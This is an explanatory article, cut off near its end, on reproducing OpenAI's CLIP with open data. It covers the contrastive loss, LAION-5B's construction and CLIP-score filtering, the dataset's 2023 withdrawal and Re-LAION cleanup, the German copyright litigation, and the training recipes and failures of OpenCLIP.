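# Reproducing CLIP on open web data such as LAION-5B, and how far the results transfer

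## What CLIP is and what it means to reproduce it

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to match images with text. The name also refers to the models that OpenAI trained this way and announced in January 2021. The method uses images from the web and the text that accompanied them, so it needs no hand-labelled images. The trained model can sort images into categories that were not chosen in advance. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that their best model correctly classified 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. ResNet-50, a well-known supervised network, achieves about the same accuracy using all of them. The one comparable earlier system had reached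 11.5%.

OpenAI published trained CLIP models but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them. Other researchers have since retrained CLIP on data that anyone can inspect, mostly lists of web images from LAION, an open research organisation. Their work lets researchers investigate which of OpenAI's findings come from the method and which come from its data. The original models are still heavily used. The count beside OpenAI's *Model Card* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows about 6.4 million downloads of one of them in one month of summer 2026.

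### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP model consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The model scales both vectors to length one and then takes their dot product, which is the only step where image and text interact. Because of the scaling, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

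Radford and colleagues trained eight such models. Five used the older ResNet design for their image encoders, and three used vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. The names of the vision transformer models appear throughout the later literature. ViT-B/32 is a "base" network that cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. ViT-L/14 is a "large" network that cuts the same image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and needs far more compute per image.

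Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and therefore N² similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. Training pushes those N up and the rest down. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

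The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. Averaging the two directions makes the loss symmetric. This kind of loss is called InfoNCE, and it predates CLIP. Radford and colleagues traced it to 2016 work on metric learning and adopted a simplified form of the version in a 2020 system for medical images.

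The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities separate. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs. Cosines never exceed 1, so without a temperature even a perfect match among 32,767 unrelated texts would get a probability of about 0.00008. OpenAI started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01 because lower values made training unstable. The released models multiply every cosine by 100, which is equivalent to $\tau = 0.01$ and suggests that $\tau$ reached that limit during training.

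A batch of three shows the arithmetic. Suppose half-trained encoders give these (invented) similarities, and let $\tau$ be 0.1.

| | "a dog" | "a wolf" | "a bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of a wolf | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Photo of a bicycle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Dividing the wolf row by 0.1 gives 3, 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. The right caption gets a probability of 7.4/28.5, or 0.26, so the row's loss is −log 0.26 = 1.35. The loss is 0.17 for the dog photo and 0.09 for the bicycle, which makes the average across the rows 0.54. In the columns, the caption "a dog" fits both animal photos equally well and has a loss of 0.72. The loss is 0.41 for "a wolf" and 0.09 for "a bicycle", which makes the column average 0.41. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, 0.47, whereas uniform guessing would give log 3, or 1.10. Most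 of the correction applies to the wolf photo, which training moves towards its own caption and away from "a dog". At a temperature of 0.01, the wolf row's loss would be about 10 instead of 1.35, so near misses come to dominate the loss as the temperature falls. Larger batches are also more likely to contain such near misses.

OpenAI chose the contrastive loss because it made training more efficient. It first trained a model to predict each caption word for word, but that model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive loss made it another four times more efficient.

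### Testing a trained model

CLIP's training doesn't directly produce a classifier, so the tester builds one by writing each class name into a sentence, or prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and encoding the sentences. Each image then gets the class whose text vector is closest to its own. This is called zero-shot classification because the model sees no labelled examples from the task. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, illustrates it with a choice between "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

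The wording of the class descriptions affects zero-shot accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the bird or the machine), and web captions rarely consist of one word. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. A reproduction tested with bare class names could therefore score nearly five points below the original because of the wording alone. They also acknowledged that they repeatedly checked full validation sets while developing CLIP, which a true zero-shot setting would not allow.

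Retrieval comes closer to what the model did in training. The tester ranks all images in a collection by their cosine similarity to a caption, or all captions by their similarity to an image. The usual measure is Recall@5, the share of queries whose correct match appears among the top five. Testers have to state the direction because scores can differ a great deal between the two. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, OpenAI's best model scored 81.5% at finding captions and 62.4% at finding images.

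Two further protocols use labelled data. Linear probing freezes the image encoder and fits a linear classifier to its output, while fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights. OpenAI preferred probes because fine-tuning can correct, and so hide, weaknesses left by pre-training. However, fitting a linear classifier on ImageNet's training images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on seven related test sets. Procedures also vary between laboratories. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the main study of CLIP on LAION data, followed OpenAI's zero-shot set-up but fitted its probes with a different optimiser and a different search over settings.

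Most comparisons between CLIP models lean on ImageNet and on five sets that show its classes under changed conditions:

- ImageNet-V2: new photographs from a repeat of the original collection procedure
- ImageNet-R: paintings, toys and other renditions
- ImageNet-Sketch: drawings
- ImageNet-A: natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong
- ObjectNet: everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places

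Cherti and colleagues added VTAB+, an average over 35 datasets that range well beyond ordinary photographs. They tested retrieval on MS-COCO and Flickr30K, a smaller collection of captioned images.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept

OpenAI named CLIP's training set WebImageText, or WIT. Later papers often call it WIT-400M, and a public Wikipedia dataset is also called WIT. Radford and colleagues first built a list of 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They added word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and any entries in WordNet, a lexical database of English, that were not already on the list. They then collected image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries, matching on text alone, and included up to 20,000 pairs per query.

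The cap was meant to keep common words from swamping rare ones. It probably affected few queries directly. If each pair counts towards one query, 400 million pairs average 800 per query, and at most 4% of the queries can have reached 20,000. The WordNet step may matter more than it seems, because ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet and the query list covers them by design. Cherti and colleagues later suspected that this curation gave OpenAI's data an affinity to ImageNet.

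On the model card, OpenAI added that the pairs came from "crawling a handful of websites" and from existing datasets such as YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs. It crawled only sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. It did not name the sites or say how it chose among pairs when a query matched more than 20,000, so someone who followed the published description could still end up with a rather different dataset.

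OpenAI's *CLIP* repository provides the model weights, the code to run them, and examples of zero-shot prediction and linear probing. OpenAI also published a list of the 15 million YFCC100M images it used. The paper includes tables of training settings and short pseudocode for the loss. OpenAI did not release the 400 million pairs or the full training code. It stated on the model card that it "will not be releasing the dataset", which it did not want used as the basis for any commercial or deployed model.

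### Three meanings of "reproduction"

Under these conditions, "reproducing CLIP" can mean several things, and a project may succeed at one while leaving the others open.

In the strict sense, a reproduction repeats OpenAI's training on OpenAI's data and obtains the same scores, within the variation between runs. That would rule out an error or a lucky run as the source of the published scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this without its training set, WIT-400M. The nearest available check uses a subset of YFCC100M with 15 million images, on which OpenAI also trained a model. According to the documentation of *OpenCLIP*, the open-source code used to train most of the reproduced models, a ResNet-50 trained with that code on this subset reached 32.7% on ImageNet, against 31.3% for OpenAI's model. This is good evidence that the open code implements the same method, but the check used one small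 model and less than 4% as many pairs as WIT-400M, so it would not have revealed problems that arise only at scale.

A looser aim is to match CLIP's scores using the same architecture and recipe but different data. Testing this requires comparing the models on many tasks, with the same prompts, image resolution and evaluation code, because similar averages can hide large differences on individual tasks. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained one ResNet-50 model on the YFCC100M subset and another on an equally large sample of WIT. Their average zero-shot scores were almost identical, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the YFCC model scored 48.6% on flower species, compared with 21.7% for the WIT model, and only 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%. The researchers guessed that photographers upload many pictures of flowers and birds, and that cars were common in their own crawl.

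Two models can also reach equal scores for different reasons, since more data or longer training can make up for worse pairs. OpenAI trained its models on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, while Cherti and colleagues trained theirs on up to 34 billion. The LAION data is also not fully independent of the original CLIP, because LAION used one of OpenAI's released CLIP models to help select its pairs.

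Reproducing CLIP can also mean confirming the paper's general claims, which other researchers build on. The paper claimed that CLIP models hold up unusually well when test conditions change. They closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on related but differently collected images. The paper also claimed that error falls predictably as compute increases. Across five ResNet models spanning a 44-fold range of compute, the average error over 36 datasets fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, although results on individual datasets were much noisier.

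Confirming a claim of the second kind takes a series of models of different sizes, trained on data other than OpenAI's and preferably on more than one dataset. A single retrained model is not enough, however well it scores. Whether the claim holds also depends on how strongly it is stated. The claim that error falls as a power of compute may survive a change of data even if the claim that it falls at a particular rate does not. Cherti and colleagues found power laws on LAION data, but with different rates from those of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had taken its YFCC100M experiment as a sign that the approach "can use any reasonably filtered collection" of image-text pairs, but that experiment used one model size and one quantity of data, so it could not have revealed a difference in rates. WIT also contained the YFCC100M images, which may have made the two training sets look more alike than they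 were, though OpenAI's researchers thought this unlikely.

### Why outsiders wanted an open version

Some questions about CLIP can't be answered without its training data. When Radford and colleagues added labels such as "gorilla" and "criminal" to a test on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model assigned about 14% of the images of Black people to non-human classes, against less than 8% for every other group. Outside researchers could repeat that test with the released weights, but they could not search the training pairs for the cause of the result or check them for leaked test images. OpenAI searched for duplicates across 35 datasets, found a median overlap of 2.2%, and estimated that overlap had raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of them. The researchers acknowledged that their detector may have missed some copies, and only OpenAI has the data to check.

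Open data would also let researchers change the training set and observe the effect, which is the only direct way to test the guess about flowers and cars. They could also train models larger than ViT-L/14, the largest that OpenAI released. In an interview for Weights & Biases' *A Deep Dive Into OpenCLIP from OpenAI*, LAION co-founder Romain Beaumont recalled that people on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, thought it "would be cool" to offer such a dataset openly, and set out to build one. Meanwhile, the first OpenCLIP experiments used only about 10 million samples.

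## Assembling an open dataset: how LAION-5B was built and what can be downloaded now

LAION announced its first large dataset, LAION-400M, in August 2021, with as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's private set. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, including those of LAION-400M. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected tens of billions of captioned images from a public archive of the web, then used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard most of them. They did not try to rebuild OpenAI's list of 500,000 queries, and they set no cap on the number of pairs per subject.

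### From web pages to candidate pairs

The archive is Common Crawl, whose operators have crawled the web since 2008 and publish a new snapshot about once a month. At the time, a snapshot held around 3 billion pages and took up about 300 tebibytes. Common Crawl also publishes metadata files that record the image tags on each page, so LAION didn't have to read the pages themselves. An image tag is the HTML that places a picture on a page, and it may carry an alt-text, which stands in for the picture when a browser can't show it. Screen readers read the alt-text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index the page. LAION kept the tags that had an alt-text, which gave it a web address and a possible caption for each image.

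Alt-text is free and plentiful, but people often write it for purposes other than describing a picture. Schuhmann and colleagues mention search-engine spam, incoherent lists of keywords and corrupted text. Much of the later filtering is meant to remove such text.

The language detector CLD3 then sorted the captions into English, another language, or no detected language. A caption went into the last group if all of the detector's predictions fell below a confidence threshold. The researchers looked through a sample of that group and found mostly short texts, such as the names of products and places.

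Next, roughly 300 rented cloud machines downloaded the images in batches of 10,000, using a database server that held about 500 million image addresses at a time. Each machine had only two virtual processors, one gigabyte of memory and a 10-megabit-per-second connection, but finished a batch in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the machines could together process about 290 to 430 million links a day, or 50 billion in four to six months. Members of LAION's Discord server also helped with the crawling and ran the CLIP model on their own computers.

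LAION then dropped every pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with images that were redundant, too large or possibly malicious. Rules like these remove icons and spacer graphics with little computation, but they don't test whether a caption is related to its image.

### The CLIP-score cut

LAION filtered the pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. It encoded the image and text of each pair and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which later literature calls the CLIP score. For captions in languages other than English, it used a multilingual version of the same model, built by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues. LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. Because the two thresholds apply to scores from different text encoders, 0.26 isn't simply a more lenient setting of the same test. This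 step removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images, leaving just under 6 billion.

When the researchers searched the finished dataset for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset", the first result was a photograph captioned "sun snow dog". Since that pair is in the dataset, its CLIP score must have been at least 0.28, or 0.26 if the detector found no language in those three words. If another site showed the same photograph with the alt-text "Click to enlarge", only the CLIP score could remove that pair. It would pass every earlier test, because the text is English and has 16 characters, and the image file is large enough.

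Invented vectors with three entries each are enough for the arithmetic. Let the image vector be (0.8, 0.6, 0), the vector for "sun snow dog" (0, 0.5, 0.87) and the vector for "Click to enlarge" (0.2, 0, 0.98). All three have a length of about one, so their dot products are the scores:

| Caption | Calculation | CLIP score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun snow dog" | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 | 0.30 | Kept |
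| "Click to enlarge" | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.98 | 0.16 | Dropped |

A score of 0.30 can indicate a good match even though the maximum is 1, because small differences in score produce large differences in probability. At a temperature of 0.01, which OpenAI's released models use, a gap of 0.14 makes the higher-scoring caption about a million times more probable than the other.

The dog's owner might instead have written "Bella, January 2021". That caption would be accurate, but the picture doesn't show the dog's name or the date, so the pair would probably score low and be removed. The filter keeps pairs that ViT-B/32 scores as similar enough, whether or not the caption is true or useful.

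### What the dataset inherits from OpenAI's model

LAION selected the public pairs for LAION-5B using scores from ViT-B/32, which OpenAI had trained on its private pairs, so the open dataset carries some of the private one's influence. If few of OpenAI's pairs showed a certain kind of object, ViT-B/32 would tend to give low scores to accurate captions of that object. Such pairs would then make up a smaller share of LAION-5B than of the web, and a new model trained on LAION-5B would have fewer examples of the object to learn from. The new model could therefore inherit the weakness without being trained on any of ViT-B/32's vectors.

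Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that a dataset filtered with CLIP inherits CLIP's flaws and biases, and that a model as small as ViT-B/32 probably let through some poorly matched pairs and removed some good ones. They started with ViT-B/32 because OpenAI had not yet released its larger models, and they kept using it for consistency. They expected the larger ViT-L/14 to produce a cleaner dataset but left testing that for later. Other groups have since tried different filters, for example to build DataComp-1B, an open dataset of about 1.4 billion pairs.

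A model trained on the filtered data can outperform the model that filtered it. The researchers trained a ViT-B/32 on the English part of LAION-5B, and it reached 65.7% on ImageNet, 2.4 points more than the OpenAI model of the same design that had selected the data. Selecting pairs with a model evidently influences the new model much less than training it to copy the old model's outputs. Still, a successful reproduction on LAION data can't show that CLIP's training method works on web data that no CLIP model has filtered. Finding out whether the filter affects how fast accuracy grows with scale takes experiments that change the filter.

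LAION's safety checks also relied on CLIP. LAION scored images for sexual content with its own classifier and for other disturbing content with a classifier called Q16, both of which work on CLIP vectors. It also used CLIP vectors to filter out illegal images. The researchers warned at the time that none of these methods was reliable enough to make a dataset safe for products.

### What a row contains

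LAION released the result in three parts:

| Part | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| English (LAION-2B) | 2.32 billion | Captions detected as English |
| Multilingual | 2.26 billion | Over 100 other languages, led by Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%) |
| No detected language | 1.27 billion | Often products and places, with some search keywords and product tags |

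Most work on reproducing CLIP uses the English part of LAION-5B. The multilingual part has about 240 million pairs in Russian alone, while the largest earlier multilingual collection the researchers knew of had about 36 million samples from Wikipedia.

Each row of the files holds an identifier, the image's URL, the caption, the image's height and width, the CLIP score, and two estimated probabilities, one that the image is sexually explicit and one that it carries a watermark. LAION flagged 3% of the images as explicit but left them in so that users could decide what to exclude.

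Because the table includes each pair's CLIP score, users can apply a stricter cutoff, such as keeping only pairs above 0.32, but not a looser one, since the dataset omits the roughly 44 billion rejected images. This limits what researchers can learn about the filter from LAION-5B. CommonPool, a later collection of largely unfiltered pairs, is better suited to such experiments.

LAION also published its pipeline code and a search page that showed the images closest to a typed phrase. Abeba Birhane and colleagues had used similar tools to document pornography and malignant stereotypes in the earlier LAION-400M, which led LAION to improve its tagging for LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues called LAION-5B a research artefact, "*not* a finished data product", and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks.

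### Links and link rot

LAION-5B contains links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION describes its datasets as offering "only links to content on the public web", so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the images from the sites that host them. This means LAION doesn't have to store billions of files or distribute other people's photographs, but the dataset decays as sites close, change their addresses or delete images.

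A large part of LAION-5B can no longer be downloaded. Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded the English research subset of Re-LAION, the 2024 re-release of LAION-5B, for a scaling-law study published in 2025. About 30% of the links were dead, which left them with 1.4 billion pairs, compared with the 2.32 billion listed in the original English part.

A smaller dataset means more repetition in a training run of fixed length. A run of 12.8 billion samples, the length OpenAI used, would go through the original English list about five and a half times, and through what Nezhurina and colleagues could still get about nine times. Schuhmann and colleagues trained two ViT-L/14 models on 34 billion samples each, one from LAION-2B and the other from LAION-400M. The first model went through its data about 15 times and scored 75.4% on ImageNet, while the second went through its data about 85 times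 and scored 73.9%. If shrinking the data almost sixfold lowered the score by 1.5 points, a loss of 40% would probably lower it by well under a point.

That estimate treats dead links as a random sample, but they probably aren't one. A shop has little reason to keep photographs of products it no longer sells, while a museum may keep its pictures at the same address for decades. Link rot could therefore change the mix of subjects as well as reduce the number of pairs, and an ImageNet score might not reflect that change.

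The image behind a link can also change. Someone could buy an expired domain and serve new pictures from the old addresses to poison the training data, an attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied. In response, LAION computed a hash for each image in early 2023. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and the type LAION used changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. Downloaders can hash their own files and reject any that don't match. This check also rejects harmless copies, such as an image that a site has compressed again.

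Two teams that download the same list in different years get different training sets. Strict reproduction is therefore hardly more feasible with LAION-5B than with OpenAI's private set, unless a team can use someone else's stored copy of the images.

### The withdrawal in December 2023

On 19 December 2023 LAION took down the LAION-5B list itself, along with LAION-400M, and told 404 Media that it was acting out of "an abundance of caution". David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. He used exact fingerprints, perceptual hashes (which still match after someone resizes or slightly alters an image) and analysis of the images themselves.

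LAION (2024) later said that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It criticised Stanford for telling the press first. LAION removed all copies and derivatives of the dataset that it knew of and urged users to delete or clean theirs.

The affair showed that LAION's filters, including those based on CLIP, had failed at a task where even a few errors are serious. The list's openness also allowed Thiel to search it. But Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, observed that even with open datasets, few people had spent time looking at what they contain.

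### How LAION checked the data for Re-LAION

LAION published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION had obtained 2.2 million hashes of known abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and 14 million from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these hashes with those it had computed in 2023 as a defence against poisoning, so its staff never had to open a suspect link.

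The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. LAION reports a total of 2,236 links, less than the sum of the three, presumably because the lists overlap. It removed them all, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as validated.

LAION overstates its case when it calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says that it "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of such links. The number covers only material that the partner organisations knew about by July 2024, and the method finds only exact copies of a file or an address, so it would miss a resized copy of a known image. LAION also doesn't explain why 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing. On the other hand, the figure may be too high because LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the matched links no longer worked.

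LAION added a broader filter that doesn't rely on known images. Most of the material that Thiel found scored above 0.95 on the 2022 classifier for explicit content, so LAION removed every pair above that score whose text also contained keywords that child-protection organisations had recommended. LAION needed the hashes to find 92 of Thiel's samples that scored lower. It concluded that current filters can't guarantee protection on their own and recommended that anyone building a web dataset obtain such hash lists.

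It also removed links to ordinary photographs of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, but only 399 links from the organisation appear in LAION's log. LAION could confirm private information at only some of these links, but it deleted every match as a precaution. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, but with a reservation.

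### The versions on offer

Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, and both are subsets of the old dataset with no new links.

| Version | What LAION removed | Share removed, by LAION's figures | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (2022) | | | Withdrawn in December 2023 |
| Re-LAION-5B research | Matched links, and pairs with suspicious text and an explicit-content score above 0.95 | 1.121% | On request |
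| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | The same, plus most other pairs with a score above 0.45 | 3.044% | On request |

Applicants must state their affiliation on Hugging Face and accept that the data may contain disturbing material. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but LAION strongly advises against using the datasets in industry or for products. Groups that still hold the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete any links missing from the new one. The missing links include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison does not reveal which links were matched.

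LAION reports removing 65 million pairs for the research version and 176 million for the safer one, but Re-LAION-5B as a whole has 5,526,641,167 pairs, over 320 million fewer than the 5.85 billion in the original. LAION doesn't explain the rest of the gap in its announcement. The two removal figures also look like estimates, since they equal the percentages in the table applied to a rounded total of 5.8 billion. When a model trained on Re-LAION is compared with an older one trained on LAION-2B, their source lists therefore differ by an undocumented amount, even before dead links are considered.

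Re-LAION remains the version to use. As of December 2026, LAION's release page lists no newer image-text dataset of this size, and the newest datasets there contain audio and video.

### The copyright case

While LAION was revising the dataset, a German court was considering whether LAION had been allowed to build it. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke had sued for an injunction to stop LAION from copying a photograph he had put online through a picture agency. LAION had downloaded the agency's preview image in the second half of 2021 to check it against its caption. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

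Because LAION publishes only links, the dispute concerns the temporary copy it needed to compute a CLIP score. Two exceptions in German law might cover that copy. Section 44b of the Copyright Act lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which the Act defines as automated analysis to obtain information such as patterns and correlations. Rights holders can opt out, but the opt-out for online works must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for data mining in scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

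The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the research exception and left open whether the general exception also applied. In the latest ruling in the case, on 10 December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal and held that both exceptions applied (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025).

A press release from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gives a fuller account of the reasoning. CEPIC, a trade body that supports the photographer, published an English text of it in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The appeal judges agreed with Kneschke that the download was a reproduction and that LAION had no licence for it. But they regarded the CLIP-score step, which compares picture and caption, as data mining in itself, because it produces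 information about whether the two match. That step brought LAION within the general exception, so the judges didn't have to decide whether training an AI model also counts as data mining.

The judges held that the agency's opt-out counted as Kneschke's own, but that it failed because he hadn't shown that a sentence in ordinary language was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. They also held that the research exception covered building the dataset, which they treated as applied research because it was methodical, verifiable and aimed at producing knowledge later. The exception applied even though companies can use the dataset too, because no company had a determining influence over LAION.

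Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the question was whether it was justified. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large quantities of data, whereas LAION compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the procedure a textbook example of data mining. Kneschke's lawyer has a point about the individual comparisons, but LAION made billions of them.

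Koch also noted that the German rules implement a European directive, so the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that a referral seemed likely. The German judges will announce their decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer the case, a final judgment will have to wait for the European court's answer.

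That court already has a related case before it, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over the chatbot Gemini. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about AI training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, but answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks the general data-mining exception usually covers training on protected works if developers have lawful access and avoid obvious pirate sources. The opinion does not bind the court, though the court often follows such opinions. This one would help those who train on LAION's lists more than LAION itself, because LAION's defence in Hamburg didn't depend on whether training is data mining.

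A German appeal court has accepted that a non-profit research group may download images from the open web to build a dataset like LAION-5B, though the judgment is not yet final. The ruling doesn't cover people who use the dataset. LAION distributes only links, so each team makes its own copies and needs its own legal basis for them. In Germany, a university could invoke the research exception, while a company would normally have to rely on the general exception and respect machine-readable opt-outs. The finding about the picture agency's terms won't necessarily help a company, because it concerned 2021 and software has since become far better at reading terms written in ordinary language.

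## Training the model: settings, failures and compute

Training the larger models on LAION's images takes hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) up to two weeks. Cherti and colleagues trained 29 models. For 27 of them, they combined three image encoders (ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14) with three amounts of data (LAION-2B, LAION-400M and an 80-million-pair subset of LAION-400M) and three lengths of training (3, 13 and 34 billion samples). They had enough compute for only one run each of the larger H/14 and g/14.

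### The recipe and its departures from OpenAI's

The researchers kept OpenAI's architectures, its loss and its optimiser, AdamW. For each weight in the network, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the next step. Two decay rates, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.98, control how quickly the averages forget old gradients, and a weight decay of 0.2 steadily pulls the weights towards zero. OpenAI used the same three values for its vision transformers. Other settings differed:

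| Setting | OpenAI | Cherti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per batch | 32,768 | 32,768 to 90,112 (at least 86,000 in 21 of 29 runs) |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 (0.0004 for L/14) | 0.001 for most runs, 0.0005 for the rest |
| Warm-up steps | 2,000 | 2,000 or 10,000 |
| Samples seen | 12.8 billion | 3, 13 or 34 billion |

The researchers chose the larger batches mainly to use their GPUs efficiently. With close to a thousand GPUs, a batch of 32,768 would give each one only about 33 pairs at a time. They instead filled each GPU's memory, which typically gave a total batch of 86,000 to 88,000 pairs. They mention using up to 1,520 Nvidia A100 GPUs, although no run in their published list used more than 1,024. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same number of samples, so they doubled the peak learning rate in most of these runs.

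Cherti and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for large batches. Mutual information, which measures how much an image reveals about its text, is at least log N − L, where N is the batch size and L is the loss. Going from 32,768 to 86,016 pairs raises the highest possible value of this lower bound from 10.4 to 11.4, but that increase can't be used to predict how much better the model will classify images.

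In every run the learning rate rose during warm-up and then fell along a cosine curve that ended when the run did. Each training length therefore needs its own run. If a 34-billion-sample run were stopped at 3 billion samples, the learning rate would still be high, and the model would look worse than one whose schedule had finished. For L/14 on LAION-2B, the two shorter runs took 60,654 GPU-hours in addition to the 122,509 for the longest.

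A long warm-up may have hurt the short runs. Eight of the nine 3-billion-sample runs used batches of about 88,000 samples, so they trained for about 34,000 steps, of which 10,000 were warm-up. These models spent 29% of their training below the intended learning rate, compared with under 3% for a 34-billion-sample run with the same settings. If the warm-up did hurt the short runs, the measured benefit of longer training is somewhat too large. The researchers did not test this.

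### Splitting the loss across GPUs

In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Most losses are easy to divide this way because each example's loss can be computed without the other examples. But CLIP's loss compares every image with every text in the batch, including those on other GPUs.

The simplest solution is for every GPU to collect all the vectors and compute the whole table of similarities. For a batch of 32,768, that table has about 1.07 billion entries and needs about 4 GB at four bytes each. For a batch of 86,016, it would need nearly 30 GB of an A100's 40 GB, not counting the model. Every GPU would also be repeating the same computation.

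Cade Gordon wrote a version of the loss for OpenCLIP that avoids this duplication. With N pairs in the batch and n on each GPU, a training step goes as follows:

1. Each GPU encodes its own n images and n texts.
2. The GPUs exchange vectors, so that each has all N image vectors and all N text vectors. This is the gather step.
3. Each GPU compares its n images with all N texts, and its n texts with all N images. The result is two strips of n × N similarities.
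4. Each GPU computes the loss for its own images and texts only.
5. Each GPU sends gradients for the vectors it received back to the GPUs that produced them. The GPUs then combine their gradients and update the model.

With 256 pairs on each of 128 GPUs, the two strips together have 16.8 million entries and take up 64 MB, compared with 4 GB for the full table. In the largest listed runs, with 84 pairs on each of 1,024 GPUs, they take up about 58 MB. The combined gradients are identical to those from the full table.

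Step 5 is easy to get wrong because PyTorch, the software library that OpenCLIP is built on, has two gather functions. The standard one sends vectors between GPUs but doesn't send gradients back, so each GPU would treat the vectors from other GPUs as constants. The other function also sends gradients back.

The batch of three from the first section shows how much of the gradient the standard function would lose if each pair were on its own GPU. The half-trained model confuses the photo of the wolf with the caption "a dog". It assigns that caption a probability of 0.71 given the photo, and that photo a probability of 0.49 given the caption. Each probability is proportional to the strength with which its half of the loss pushes the two vectors apart. The wolf's GPU computes the first push and the caption's GPU computes the second, so the caption's vector should receive a total of about 1.2.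 If gradients can't pass through the gather step, it receives only 0.49. Training would continue with the wrong gradients and no error message.

### Failures halfway through

The L/14, H/14 and g/14 runs all broke down about halfway through. Romain Beaumont, who trained H/14 and g/14, reported in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (2022) that the loss rose and then levelled off at about 11. Guessing uniformly among the 79,104 texts in an H/14 batch gives a loss of 11.3, so a model at that level has lost nearly everything it learned.

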